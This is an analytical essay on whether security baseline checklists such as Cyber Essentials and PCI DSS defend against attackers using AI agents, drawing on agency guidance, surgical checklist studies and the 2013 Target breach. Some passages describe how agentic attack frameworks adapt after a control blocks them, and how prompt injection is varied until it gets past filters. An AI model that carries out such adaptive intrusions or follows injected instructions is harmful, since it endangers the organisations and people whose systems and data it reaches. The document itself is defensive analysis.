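# Whether compliance checklists help or hinder defence against adaptive AI attackers

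## Security checklists and attackers who adapt

A security checklist, or baseline list, is a published set of protective measures, called controls, that every organisation in its scope should have in place. Examples include installing software updates promptly and using multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password. Compliance means showing an assessor, a regulator or a customer that the organisation meets the list. An organisation can have every control without holding a certificate, or still hold a certificate after its controls have lapsed.

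Organisations have relied on security checklists for more than twenty years, and practitioners have argued over them for about as long. Supporters think most break-ins exploit ordinary neglect, which a checklist corrects cheaply. Critics think organisations end up pursuing certification and lose sight of the attacker. Others favour threat-informed defence, which starts with the methods known attackers use, then chooses and tests controls against them. The argument has intensified since September 2026. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority on computer security, has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks over those months.

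### One list, from requirement to certificate

Cyber Essentials is a British certification scheme that NCSC designed and a company called IASME runs. In NCSC's *Cyber Essentials*, the public guide to the scheme, the agency recommends it as the minimum for organisations of all sizes and likens most attacks to a thief trying the front door. The full requirements, in NCSC's *Cyber Essentials* (2026), take up 25 pages and fall under five headings:

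- Firewalls: block unauthenticated connections from outside by default, and keep the firewall's own settings page off the internet unless there is a documented need and extra protection.
- Secure configuration: remove accounts and software that nobody needs, and change default passwords.
- Security update management: install fixes for serious flaws within 14 days of release.
- User access control: give people only the access their role needs, use administrator accounts for administration alone, and always use multifactor authentication on cloud services.
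- Malware protection: run anti-malware software, or let only approved applications run.

Some requirements are very exact. An organisation that relies on slowing down password guesses, for instance, must allow no more than ten in five minutes.

The updates rule gives organisations 14 days to apply urgent fixes. A fix counts as urgent if the vendor calls the flaw critical or high risk, if the flaw scores 7 or more out of 10 on a common severity scale, or if the vendor gives no details of severity. NCSC presents the 14 days as a compromise, since a longer period would be a serious risk and a shorter one might not be practical. An organisation can therefore leave a serious, publicly known flaw open for two weeks and still comply. The exposure window is the time during which an attacker can exploit a known weakness before someone fixes it.

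IASME turns the rule into two questions about whether the organisation installs all high-risk or critical updates within 14 days. One covers operating systems and network equipment, and the other covers applications. Under changes IASME announced in *Important Update* (2026), an organisation that answers "no" to either question fails the whole assessment. It also fails if it lacks multifactor authentication on any cloud service that offers it, even as a paid extra. The changes apply to applicants who opened an account after 26 April 2026.

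The applicant fills in the answers, a board member or equivalent signs them, and an assessor marks them. At this basic level, nobody from outside tests the computers. The certificate lasts a year but describes the organisation only on the day of issue. The signatory must now acknowledge a duty to maintain the controls until the certificate expires. Prices start at £320 plus tax. In November 2026 the government cut the cost for small and medium-sized firms by three quarters, to between £80 and £125, according to DCMS's press release *New Government-backed cyber security protections could save UK businesses thousands* (2026).

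Cyber Essentials Plus covers the same controls and adds a technical test, in which an assessor examines a random sample of devices. IASME's auditors found that a small number of organisations failed the test, updated only the devices in the sample, and then passed. The devices they did not update were coverage gaps, meaning systems that lack a control the organisation has adopted. An assessor who retests must now check both the original sample and a new one, and an organisation that fails again also loses its basic certificate. Applicants can no longer change their self-assessment in response to the Plus results.

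The new rule stops the trick, but a sample can still miss devices that lack an update. If 5% of the devices on a large network lack one, ten devices picked at random will include none of them about 60% of the time (0.95 to the tenth power).

Scope matters as much as testing. An organisation may certify only part of itself if a firewall or similar barrier separates that part from the rest, but it can't leave out cloud services or the devices staff use. The scheme doesn't cover custom-written parts of web applications or contractors' own devices. It recommends backups but doesn't require them, despite the threat of ransomware. Applicants must now describe any exclusions to the assessor, but that description stays private, so a customer can look up what a certificate covers but must work out what it excludes. A new badge for managed IT services is similarly limited. KBY Technologies' *Cyber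 Essentials Compatible Managed Service* explains that the badge applies to one named service and does not certify the firm that buys the service.

### Other kinds of list

Cyber Essentials is prescriptive, meaning that NCSC names the measure and often the number of days allowed for it. ISO 27001, an international standard, sets out a management system, a process by which an organisation assesses its own risks, decides what to do about them and keeps records of both. An outcome-based framework states the result and lets the organisation choose how to achieve it. On software updates, an assessor with a prescriptive list can check whether the organisation installed a fix within 14 days, while one with an outcome-based framework has to judge whether the organisation manages its known weaknesses well enough, which takes more skill and leaves more room for disagreement.

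| Standard | Type | Contents | Who must follow it |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCI DSS (payment card industry) | Prescriptive | Twelve headline requirements, with detailed tests | Businesses that store, process or transmit card data, by contract |
| CIS Controls (Center for Internet Security, a US non-profit) | Prescriptive | 18 groups of safeguards, with a basic set for small firms | Generally voluntary; some US states give legal protection to firms that follow it |
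| Essential Eight (Australia) | Prescriptive | Eight measures, backups among them, at graded levels | Federal government departments and agencies; advice for everyone else |
| ISO 27001 | Management system | A risk process, with a catalogue of 93 controls to consider | Voluntary, though customers often demand it |
| NIST Cybersecurity Framework (US) | Outcome-based | Results under six functions, from governance to recovery | Federal agencies; voluntary for others |
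| Cyber Assessment Framework (UK) | Outcome-based | 14 principles, with indicators of good practice | Government departments, and operators of essential services whose regulators use it |

Cyber Essentials is only partly voluntary, because although no general law obliges British firms to hold it, the government requires it of many of its suppliers. DSIT's *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024), a study for the UK's science and technology ministry, drew on a survey of 606 current and former certificate holders. The most common main reason for first getting certified, given by 35%, was that a government contract required it.

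Holding one type of certificate is also a poor guide to whether an organisation would pass another. Of the 53 organisations the evaluators found with ISO 27001 but without Cyber Essentials, 42% said they met only some of the Cyber Essentials controls. That is about 22 organisations reporting on themselves, so the percentage deserves little weight. Still, we would expect this result if ISO 27001 certifies how an organisation chooses its controls but leaves it fairly free in which ones it chooses.

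### Three questions about whether lists work

People who disagree about whether lists work are often answering different questions:

1. Do the controls work, where an organisation really has them?
2. Does certifying them add anything?
3. Does either still help against an attacker who watches the defence and changes method?

DSIT cites a 2015 evaluation by Such and colleagues, which found that the Cyber Essentials controls removed the threat from 99% of the internet-based vulnerabilities examined, all of which were a threat without the controls. This is strong evidence for the controls, but it doesn't show how many certified firms have them on every machine.

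Certification is harder to judge, because the certificate holders in DSIT's survey thought it highly likely that they would have adopted the controls anyway. If they are right, the certificate itself did little to protect them, and any comparison of certified with uncertified firms is partly a comparison of careful firms with careless ones. The 92% reduction in insurance claims that NCSC advertises in *Cyber Essentials* may partly reflect that difference. But the evaluators suspected that the holders were overconfident, with some reason, because holders also said in interviews that certification had revealed weaknesses they hadn't known about. They would have been unlikely to fix those unprompted. Certification can also help a holder's potential customers. Just under half of the certificate holders said they saved time on security checks when a potential supplier had a certificate.

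Neither line of evidence settles what happens when the attacker adapts. A control can work well for years against attackers who try one thing and leave, but lose much of its value against one who keeps looking for a machine that lacks it. Other controls work almost as well against a patient attacker. If a company takes a server off the internet altogether, repeated attempts to reach it from outside won't help the attacker. So the third question probably has to be answered for each control separately rather than once for the whole list.

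DSIT's evaluators say Cyber Essentials addresses common attacks that use tools and techniques "readily available on the internet" and are carried out by people who may have little technical skill. Some of the software that now fits this description behaves very differently from the tools of ten years ago.

### What makes an attacker adaptive

An adaptive attacker observes the defence and changes method in response. Good human intruders have always done this, but the time and attention it took limited how many targets they could handle. In this dispute, "adaptive AI attacker" can mean either someone who uses AI agents against ordinary networks or someone who attacks AI systems.

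Most of the recent alarm concerns AI agents attacking ordinary networks. The US Government Accountability Office's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) defines an AI agent as a system that works autonomously on complex tasks and makes decisions as conditions change. An agentic offensive framework is software that uses such agents, built on language models, to carry out stages of an intrusion with little human direction. The US cybersecurity agency CISA names ARTEX, PentAGI and several others in *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), and has responded to numerous incidents involving them in governments and critical infrastructure.

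The NCSC says the frameworks came from red teaming, in which an organisation authorises an attack on its own systems to test its defences. Attackers then adopted them. One maker, ThreatBook, withdrew the open-source version of its testing tool CyberStrikeAI after criminals misused it, but independent copies remain available, according to The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026).

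AI agents differ from older automated tools in that they use the result of each action to choose the next. A fixed script runs a prewritten list of checks in order, and the result of one check changes the next only where the programmer planned for it, if at all. An organisation that has closed every weakness on the list is safe from that script, however many times it runs. In an agentic framework, software gives the model a goal and a set of tools. The model chooses an action, a tool carries it out, and the software returns the result to the model, which chooses again. This continues until the agent reaches the goal or the operator runs out of money or patience.

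If a company has fixed the flaw that an attacker tries first, a script records a failure and moves on to the next company. An AI agent is refused too, but the server's reply may reveal something about its software, which the agent can use to pick another known weakness. Or the agent may search instead for a password left in a public file. If multifactor authentication blocks the password, the agent can look for an older system where that control is off. Each control has worked, but the agent has still got closer to the one system that the controls don't cover.

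That example uses no new techniques. CISA is firm that the frameworks change only the speed of attacks, the number of organisations targeted and the variety of routes tried, not the methods attackers use or the weaknesses they target. According to Martin, NCSC says the frameworks search exhaustively, learn instantly from failures and cost little to run. Both descriptions can be true if the frameworks adapt by choosing quickly among known methods. In TrustedSec's *Accuracy Through Volume of Fire*, security tester Justin Elze attributes the frameworks' results mainly to the number and breadth of their attempts, including follow-ups that change along the way.

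Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, expects that as more attackers learn to ask models for the same techniques, scaffolding (the software around the model) will set the most dangerous users apart.

Observation is a weak point in the loop, because a model that misreads a result bases its next choice on the mistake. In the agent-led campaign that Irregular's *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated* discusses, the model regularly claimed access it did not have, and the human operators were slowed down by having to check whether stolen credentials worked. NCSC reports that current frameworks are also noisy and easy to detect, though it does not assume they will stay that way.

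Attackers can also adapt before they attack. GAO describes a June 2026 case in which attackers built a laboratory to test malicious software. Their agents gathered techniques from published security research, tried them against different security products and reported the results. A victim of the finished malware might see no sign of adaptation, because the trial and error happened in the laboratory.

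An attacker can target an AI system through prompt injection, which means placing hostile instructions in material that a model will process, such as an email or a web page, so that the model acts on them. An adaptive attacker sees which wording fails and tries another. This makes prompt injection hard to cover with a checklist. A firm can verify that it has installed a patch for a known flaw, but a filter that stops one wording may let the next one through. In published guidance, CISA and partner agencies advise organisations that run their own AI agents to use layered defences and threat modelling, and not to give agents broad access to sensitive data or critical systems. Restricting access does not depend on recognising the attacker's wording, because an agent without access to payroll data can't disclose it.

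## The case that baseline lists protect against AI attackers

British and American security agencies think the usual controls still work against attackers who use AI agents, and that organisations now have more reason to adopt them. The NCSC wrote in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), a blog post of 24 November, that "AI does not make established cyber security controls obsolete". Martin, who quotes the post at length, reports that the NCSC found nothing new among the weaknesses the attack frameworks exploit, and that the agency thinks best practice can prevent nearly all the attacks it has seen. But organisations have less room for error, because an attacker can now take minutes to find a forgotten access key that might once have gone unnoticed for years.

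Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, made much the same argument when he launched the agency's annual review on 3 November. In the advance text, quoted in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026), he warns of a sharp rise in incidents, "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us" but because attackers can now find, on a huge scale, vulnerabilities that organisations have tolerated for too long. He blames organisations that keep obsolete systems running and put off upgrades to save money. According to the review, even state-linked hackers often exploit flaws that have a fix the victim has been slow to install.

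Jason Bilnoski, a deputy assistant director in the FBI's cyber division, told a conference in September 2026 that "the same things that would have prevented the attacks of yesterday" will stop those of the next 18 months (Geller, 2026, *Don’t let AI distract from cybersecurity basics, officials and executives warn*). He was referring to ten controls, including multifactor authentication, that the FBI had promoted earlier that year. According to Starks (2026), in *FBI officials say AI is bolstering adversaries*, he based this prediction on FBI investigations, in which investigators keep finding the same basic failings even when the attacker used AI.

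### What CISA asks organisations to do

CISA said in its 30 November alert that the frameworks bring speed and scale but no new techniques, and it urged organisations to act immediately on a list of familiar measures. Cyber Essentials requires only some of these measures.

| Recommended action | What it does to an intruding agent | Does Cyber Essentials require it? |
|---|---|---|
| Take systems off the internet, or add other protection where that isn't feasible | Leaves it fewer systems to probe | Partly: firewalls must block unauthenticated connections by default |
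| Install updates promptly, highest risks first | Closes known flaws | Yes, within 14 days for serious flaws |
| Use phishing-resistant multifactor authentication (a login that doesn't work on a fake website) and retire older login methods | Makes a stolen password much less useful | Partly: multifactor authentication on cloud services |
| Give every account and process the least access it needs | Limits what a captured account can reach | Yes, for people's accounts |
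| Divide the network into separate zones | Hinders movement from one system to the next | Only to leave part of the organisation out of the certificate |
| Keep logs in a separate, protected system, and watch for bursts of activity, disabled security tools and odd outgoing traffic | Helps defenders notice it and work out what it did | No |
| Rehearse the response, name people who may cut systems off, and practise preserving evidence | Shortens its time inside | No |

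The last two rows are based on the assumption that some attacks will get through. CISA calls the full set of measures defence in depth and thinks it matters more now than before. A firm could hold a Cyber Essentials certificate and still have much of CISA's advice left to follow, so the agencies' confidence in "the basics" doesn't automatically apply to every published list of basics.

The NCSC's claim that best practice would prevent nearly everything has a similar problem. The term is so broad that after almost any break-in an investigator can name some good practice that would have stopped it, but a baseline list has to include that practice beforehand. One of the NCSC's examples is an unprotected API, an interface through which programs exchange data. Cyber Essentials doesn't cover an API that a firm wrote itself as part of a web application.

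### Why cheaper attacks might make lists more valuable

The agencies' reasoning comes to roughly this:

1. Attackers mostly use known weaknesses, because these are the cheapest way in.
2. AI agents make known weaknesses cheaper still to find and exploit.
3. Baseline controls close such weaknesses.
4. Many organisations lack those controls on some or all of their systems.
5. Therefore the next organisation to adopt the list gains more protection than it would have gained before.

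An FBI figure supports the first premise. The American Hospital Association, summarising conversations with two FBI officials, reports that roughly 95% of breaches exploit at least one weakness covered by the bureau's ten controls. It adds that hostile states have advanced capabilities but rarely need them. The 95% figure is less informative than it looks, because the ten controls include broad ones such as managing vulnerabilities and managing suppliers' risks, and most breaches will touch at least one of those. The figure also doesn't show how many attackers would have found another way in if the victim had closed the weakness they used.

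The agencies have good reason to think AI lowers the cost of attacks. Martin, citing the NCSC's post, reports that attackers can download the frameworks and run them on cheap open models, or buy access to commercial models from illegal resellers.

It is also plausible that many organisations lack the controls. Microsoft's *The security implementation gap* (2026) attributes successful attacks to basic controls that are missing or inconsistently applied. Microsoft sells security products, so it has an interest in this diagnosis, but the distinction between missing and inconsistently applied controls is useful. A firm that has never used multifactor authentication gains a lot by adopting it, while a firm that has adopted it but has gaps in coverage needs someone to find them.

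Baseline controls can prevent more break-ins even when they stop a smaller share of them, as an invented example shows. Suppose a firm without the controls has a 10% chance of a break-in each year, and the controls would stop nine break-ins in ten. Adopting them lowers the chance to 1%, a reduction of nine percentage points. Now suppose cheap AI agents raise the unprotected firm's chance to 40% and try more routes, so the controls would stop only six break-ins in ten. Adopting them then lowers the chance from 40% to 16%, a reduction of 24 points.

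So the conclusion can hold even if AI agents make the controls noticeably less effective. On these numbers, adoption is worth more than it used to be as long as the controls stop at least 23% of break-ins. But a firm that adopts them still faces a 16% risk, compared with 10% without any controls before the agents arrived. Horne can therefore recommend the basics and predict a sharp rise in incidents without contradiction, because the controls can matter more than ever even if they don't keep firms as safe as before.

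Following a baseline list probably does less to divert attackers to other firms when those attackers use AI agents. When attackers had to ration their own time, a firm could protect itself partly by being harder to break into than its neighbours. An attacker whose agents cost little to run can try all of them. The firm still benefits from each weakness it closes.

### How much depends on today's attackers

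The claim that attackers prefer known weaknesses applies to attackers in 2026, and it holds only while new weaknesses are harder to find. AI is also making new ones easier to find. Horne mentions major technology providers fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update, and the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, fixing more than a thousand in a month. At the start of November, experts had not seen a corresponding rise in exploitation. If attackers start finding many flaws before vendors do, victims will have no update to install. A rule about installing updates won't help them then, though limits on what each system can reach still would.

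The NCSC seems to expect known flaws to remain useful to attackers for some time. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, a summary of a lecture by Horne at the London defence think tank, reports the agency's assessment that by 2028 attackers will probably use AI to exploit known vulnerabilities in old technology across critical infrastructure. This supports the case for basics, but operators can't always follow the update rule. If the maker of an old control system no longer issues fixes, the operator has to replace or isolate the system.

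The claim that baseline controls close the weaknesses attackers use also partly describes present attacks. The NCSC cautions that attacks may become less noisy "if future frameworks prioritise stealth". Watching for bursts of activity, as CISA recommends, would then be less likely to catch an agent, but a patched flaw would be no easier to exploit. Stealth therefore threatens monitoring more than it threatens most of the preventive controls on a baseline list.

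Stolen credentials are a difficult case, because an intruder who logs in as a member of staff can avoid drawing much attention. CyberScoop's *FBI says even in an AI-powered world, security basics still matter* covers a talk Bilnoski gave before his September remarks, in which he said intruders already move through networks this way and advised defenders to search as if the adversary were already inside. That advice is sensible, but it goes well beyond checking that controls are in place.

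Bilnoski also told that audience not to worry about the speed of AI attacks, since the basics would prevent the intrusion. That advice is reasonable for controls that are already working when the attack begins, such as keeping a server off the internet, but much less reassuring for controls that depend on someone acting in time, such as installing updates. Colleen Ferranti, another FBI official, said at the September conference that organisations can no longer patch quarterly and must patch continuously, according to risk.

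By the end of November the FBI was emphasising speed more. *FBI Countershift runs 90 days across all 55 field offices* (Constantin, 2026) describes a campaign that names six shifts in how attackers work and one defensive action for each. Brett Leatherman, head of the FBI's cyber division, said that attackers using the ARTEX framework had sometimes gone from targeting an organisation to gaining privileged access in under three hours. The FBI wants organisations to decide in advance which protections can take effect automatically and who may approve a response that could interrupt an essential service. It also tells them to patch continuously and to check each update before installing it, in case an attacker has tampered with the software, but these checks take time.

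Most of this refines familiar controls, so it doesn't refute Bilnoski. But "the same things" will stop the next attacks only if organisations do some of them much faster.

### What happened when surgeons used a checklist

There is also an argument for checklists that has nothing to do with AI. Busy people skip steps they know well, and a list reduces these omissions. An administrator of 200 servers can miss updating three of them even if they know updates matter. The best-known evidence for this argument comes from operating theatres.

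In *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009) studied a 19-item World Health Organization checklist in eight hospitals in eight countries. Surgical teams went through it aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first incision and before the patient left the room. The items were simple, such as confirming who the patient was, giving antibiotics within the hour before cutting and counting the sponges. The researchers followed 3,733 patients before the hospitals introduced the checklist and 3,955 afterwards. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share of patients with complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0%.

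This was a before-and-after comparison, not a randomised trial, so something else could have caused part of the improvement. Still, staff did leave out less: the share of patients who received all six of the basic safety measures the researchers tracked rose from 34.2% to 56.7%.

The individual hospitals are more puzzling. At one of them, the share of patients who got antibiotics at the right time rose from 29.8% to 96.2%, while infections of the surgical wound fell from 20.5% to 3.6%. That is just what we would expect if the list works by preventing omissions. At another, staff were already carrying out all six measures for 94% of patients and carried on at the same rate, yet complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. Haynes and colleagues suggest that the team briefings may have helped, or that people worked more carefully because they knew they were in a study. (Having an observer in the room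 made no difference to the overall result.)

A larger test followed in Ontario, where the health ministry made hospitals report publicly, from July 2010, how often they used a checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared three months before adoption with three months after it at 101 hospitals, covering 109,341 procedures before and 106,370 after. The adjusted death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither change was statistically significant. The data fit anything from a 20% fall in the odds of death to a 3% rise, so the checklist may have helped a little, but it did not produce the near-halving of deaths seen in 2009.

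The hospitals reported 92% compliance at first and at least 98% afterwards. Lucian Leape of Harvard, who wrote the accompanying editorial, doubted such figures, as the title of The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely* suggests. Urbach and colleagues cite a Dutch hospital where staff fully completed a mandatory checklist in only 39% of operations. The odds of death there fell only for patients whose checklist was complete. The researchers caution that selection probably explains much of this. Staff might, for example, skip the form in an emergency.

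Ontario's hospitals may also have had less to gain. In the 2009 study, deaths fell from 2.1% to 1.0% at the hospitals in poorer countries, while the fall from 0.9% to 0.6% at the richer ones could have been chance. This fits the agencies' premise that a list helps most where people lack the basics. But it doesn't explain why complications fell significantly at the richer hospitals in 2009 and hardly changed in Ontario. Urbach and colleagues counted complications from administrative records, which may have hidden some change. Later work hasn't settled the matter. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, found that checklists reduced adverse events inconsistently.

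### When the opponent looks for the omission

Surgical teams use their checklist at the moment when someone might forget a step. A security certificate usually involves answering questions once a year, which is closer to how Ontario's hospitals reported to the ministry. If the agencies want the benefits Haynes and colleagues found, they should prioritise checks that run whenever someone sets up a server or opens an account over annual declarations.

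Preventing omissions matters more against an adaptive AI attacker than in surgery, but only if the organisation prevents nearly all of them. Across the eight hospitals, the share of patients who got antibiotics at the right time rose from 56% to 83%. Each extra patient benefited, and the remaining 17% were in no more danger than before, because bacteria don't seek out the patients who were missed. An AI agent, however, searches a network for unprotected servers, so a company that raises its coverage from 56% to 83% of servers may gain very little if the agent needs only one way in. The company gains much more from covering the last few servers, provided the agent has no equally easy route elsewhere.

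Surgical risks also don't adapt to the checklist. Giving antibiotics on time doesn't make a patient more likely to bleed, whereas an AI agent that fails with a stolen password will try an unpatched server next. And since security lists are public, attackers can plan around their requirements, including the 14 days Cyber Essentials allows for urgent fixes.

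## The case that compliance weakens defence

Critics argue that working towards a certificate can leave an organisation worse defended than it would otherwise have been. This is a stronger claim than that a certificate doesn't make an organisation safe, which everyone in the dispute accepts. The PCI Security Standards Council, which publishes the payment card standard PCI DSS, says in *Council CTO on Verizon's 2018 Payment Security Report* (2018) that compliance "should never be seen as the end goal for security". Much of the critics' evidence shows only that certified organisations still have weaknesses, but some of it does support the stronger claim.

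In *COMMAND* (2022), Columbia University computer scientists Hastings, Piersma and Sethumadhavan repeat the common criticisms that checklists adapt slowly to new threats, give people a false sense of security and turn compliance into paperwork. They grant that checklists can bring real improvements, and they don't want to leave security to the market. They would require manufacturers to devote a fixed share of resources to security but let them decide how to use it. In their simulations, a 10% requirement raised the share of scenarios in which attackers took nothing from about 65% to 73%. But they compared this requirement with having no requirement, so the result doesn't show that it would work better than a checklist.

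### Faults in the standards themselves

The most detailed evidence comes from *Compliance Cautions* (Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues, 2020), which examines what could go wrong in an organisation that followed a standard perfectly and did nothing else. It covers three American standards, for federal tax information, card payments and the electric grid. Six researchers, with 14 years' security experience on average, each read the tax standard line by line and noted every requirement that could lead to poor security. They discarded any problem they couldn't all agree on, then split into smaller groups for the other two standards. They rated each problem by how likely it was and how much damage it could do.

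| Standard | Controls | Problems | Extremely high risk | High | Moderate | Low | Confirmed by outside experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRS Publication 1075 (tax information) | 309 | 81 | 2 | 13 | 32 | 34 | 17 of 20 reviewed |
| PCI DSS 3.2 (card payments) | 851 | 46 | 0 | 8 | 22 | 16 | 18 of 20 reviewed |
| NERC CIP 007-6 (electric grid) | 79 | 21 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 10 | 1 of 9 reviewed |

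The outside experts were two compliance officials from New York City's cyber command, a representative of a PCI council member and a co-author of the grid standards. Together they reviewed 49 of the 148 problems, confirming 36, calling ten plausible and rejecting three. The sample favoured the more serious problems, so we can infer little from it about the other 99. The experts also disagreed more than the totals suggest. The grid expert confirmed only one problem and called seven plausible, partly because other documents in the same family of standards fill some of the gaps. He may have been generous to the standards because he had helped write them, but he also knew them best.

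Organisations often do more than the standard requires. In New York, a board had to approve every software installation and an automatic tool reported each new device on the network, which dealt with two of the problems. The 148 problems are therefore weaknesses that an organisation could have if it did only what the standard requires, and the study doesn't show how many organisations do that.

Many of the problems are omissions. PCI DSS set no deadline for fixing weaknesses found in a penetration test (an authorised attack). The tax standard let technicians restore a backup without checking whether the attacker had already infected it. An organisation that follows such a rule still has a weakness that it would probably have had without the rule.

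The tax standard required people to change their passwords regularly, which encourages them to write the new ones down near their desks. Stevens and colleagues conclude that the tax agency, the IRS, had forced organisations into a worse decision than they might have made themselves. This is the clearest example of compliance making security worse rather than just leaving gaps, though it concerns only one rule.

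The standards bodies responded very differently when the researchers tried to report what they had found:

- The IRS sent only automated replies to nine attempts over three months.
- The PCI council said its draft of version 4 already extended the standard's protections beyond the isolated part of the network that holds card data. It was also considering the researchers' comments on ambiguous wording.
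- The grid expert promised to raise the findings in working groups, but the next revision was years away.
- NIST, the US standards agency, offered to use the findings in future documents. The IRS had copied the section with about half of its problems from an old NIST catalogue, which NIST had since updated twice.

None of the three standards had a channel for reporting faults in the standard itself. The organisations that track software flaws didn't want the reports, because a compliance document isn't software.

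### When the minimum becomes the target

An organisation that is penalised for falling short of a standard but not rewarded for exceeding it has a reason to stop at the minimum. On the American grid, fines can reach $1 million a day, and companies can incur them even for problems they report themselves. The grid expert told Stevens and colleagues that this discourages companies from taking extra precautions, since a company that looks harder may find a problem it is then fined for. A separate machine for storing logs would help investigators after an attack, but it also gives auditors another device to find fault with.

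PCI DSS created a similar incentive on a smaller scale. Assessors had to make extra checks only if a company used wireless scanning or automated monitoring, so a company worried about failing could avoid the checks by not using those controls. The researchers rated this a low risk, but it is still good evidence that compliance can do harm, because a sensible manager might drop a protective measure in order to pass.

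Legal protection may have the same effect. *NIST's Software UnStandards* (Choi, 2025) describes a 2018 Ohio law that shields businesses from liability for data breaches if they adopt appropriate controls, such as those in NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. The law gives a business with hardly any controls a reason to adopt some, but a business that already qualifies gets no further protection by doing more. The law could therefore raise standards among careless businesses and lower them among careful ones, and the overall effect would depend on how many there are of each.

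*Above and Beyond* (Stevens, Kokulu and colleagues, 2022) describes organisations that exceed the minimum by adding their own measures to fill gaps they see in compliance programmes. The grid expert had audited some facilities that went beyond the standard and others that followed it exactly as written. Critics also say that compliance takes money and staff from other security work, which would hurt even organisations that want to do more.

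### What the auditor sees

NIST says nobody should use its compliance documents as audit checklists. But all four experts in the 2020 study had seen auditors go through standards line by line, and two described auditing that way themselves.

This kind of audit may not show whether a control works. The tax standard, for example, required an inventory of devices but didn't require anyone to check it against the devices that should be on the network. If an attacker had connected their own machine, staff might record it as legitimate, and the auditor would find a complete inventory.

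Compliance can also lapse between inspections. A payment card assessor told Stevens and colleagues that companies often put off repairs, then assign one or two people full time for the 30 to 40 days before an inspection. Verizon (2015), whose security business assesses companies against PCI DSS, reported that only 29% were still fully compliant less than a year after passing. Verizon's *Only 1 in 4 global organizations keep cardholder payment data secure* (2020) put the share of organisations maintaining full compliance at 27.9%. Some of the lapses may have been trivial, since missing one requirement ends full compliance.

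Some organisations have also made audits easier by rearranging their networks and teams so that fewer systems fall within scope. This can improve security, because a payment system that is properly cut off from everything else is harder to attack. But it weakens defence when a company neglects the systems outside the audit. Under the version of PCI DSS that the researchers read, a company could pass with no security controls outside the part of the network that held card data. An intruder could start in the neglected part and look for a way into the protected one.

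### Following the guide without understanding it

Some of the harm happens before an audit, when staff have to turn a requirement into a setting on a computer. In *From Paranoia to Compliance*, Busch, Klostermeyer and colleagues (2025) studied 316 posts about hardening (configuring systems to resist attack) from June 2017 to June 2023 on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. They sorted the posts by subject, the writer's reason for asking and the kind of difficulty.

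Busch and colleagues found that guidelines were "widely used but often misleading". Sixty posts concerned guidelines and benchmarks, and 32 of those dealt with the CIS Benchmarks, which give detailed settings for particular products. In 46 posts, the writer wanted to comply with a regulation, guideline or standard. One writer said they weren't "a Linux/Solaris guy" but had been told to deal with an item on a hardening checklist for such a system. Another had applied a firewall rule that blocked all outgoing traffic and immediately lost their connection to the server. A third had stopped office staff from shutting down their computers without logging in, and when the staff complained, asked whether there was a good reason for the rule. Busch and colleagues think the rule was meant for servers.

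People rarely post a question when everything has gone well, so these posts can't show how often guidelines mislead. The researchers warn against treating their counts as statistics. The posts do show how people can comply with a rule without knowing what it is for. Someone who doesn't know why a rule exists is less likely to notice when it doesn't fit, or when an attacker has found a way round it.

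There is less evidence that compliance creates false confidence. Critics often treat this as obvious, and the British evaluators of Cyber Essentials suspected that certificate holders were overconfident. A proper test would compare managers' beliefs about their defences with the results of an authorised attack, before and after certification. None of the studies above ran such a test.

### Choosing victims from the rulebook

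A public standard can also help attackers choose their victims. The grid standards divide facilities into three tiers by how much power they produce, and smaller producers have fewer controls to meet. The grid expert worried that attackers could use public information to find those facilities and exploit any missing controls. He wanted the same controls at every facility.

The rulebook is less useful to attackers whose AI agents can easily try every facility. Keeping it secret would do little to stop them and would make it much harder for defenders to use. The expert's remedy would help whether or not attackers choose their victims, provided the smaller producers could afford it.

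### Target, 2013

The finance chief of the American retailer Target told the Senate that the security company Trustwave had certified Target as compliant with PCI DSS on 20 September 2013 (Mulligan, 2014, *Written Questions for the Record of Chairman Leahy for John J. Mulligan*). Attackers broke in less than eight weeks later. The certificate covered only the part of the network that handled card payments.

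The Senate Commerce Committee's *A "Kill Chain" Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014) reconstructs the breach from press and expert accounts. The attackers sent infected emails to Fazio Mechanical Services, a refrigeration contractor that used Target's network for billing and paperwork, and stole its login. They entered Target's network on 12 November. Nobody has established publicly how they got from there to the cash registers. They tried their malware on a few registers first and had infected most of them by the end of the month. The malware copied card details from each register's memory, where they were briefly unencrypted.

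Target's security software raised urgent alerts on 30 November, when the attackers installed a second program to send out the stolen data. Staff didn't react, and they hadn't allowed the software to delete malware automatically. Starting on 2 December, the attackers sent out 11 gigabytes over two weeks. Target learned of the theft from the Justice Department on 12 December. The attackers stole the details of about 40 million cards and personal data on up to 70 million customers.

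| What went wrong | Had PCI DSS required something that might have prevented it? |
|---|---|
| The attackers logged in with a contractor's stolen password | Unclear: it required a second proof of identity for remote access to payment networks, but the login was probably for a separate billing system |
| They moved through the network to the registers | Yes: access controls for all users |
| They may have used a default account in management software | Yes: removing or changing default accounts that nobody needs |
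| They installed malware on registers and servers | Yes: monitoring important system files for changes |
| Staff did not act on the alerts | The Senate report cites no requirement |

Days after the theft became public, Target commissioned a confidential review from Verizon, and its findings support the second row. According to KrebsOnSecurity (2015), which obtained the review, nothing inside the network would have stopped an intruder from reaching every cash register in every store. The review also found that investigators could crack most of Target's passwords within a week (IT World Canada, *Investigators took only a week to crack bulk of Target's passwords*). The network probably didn't become that open in the eight weeks after the assessment.

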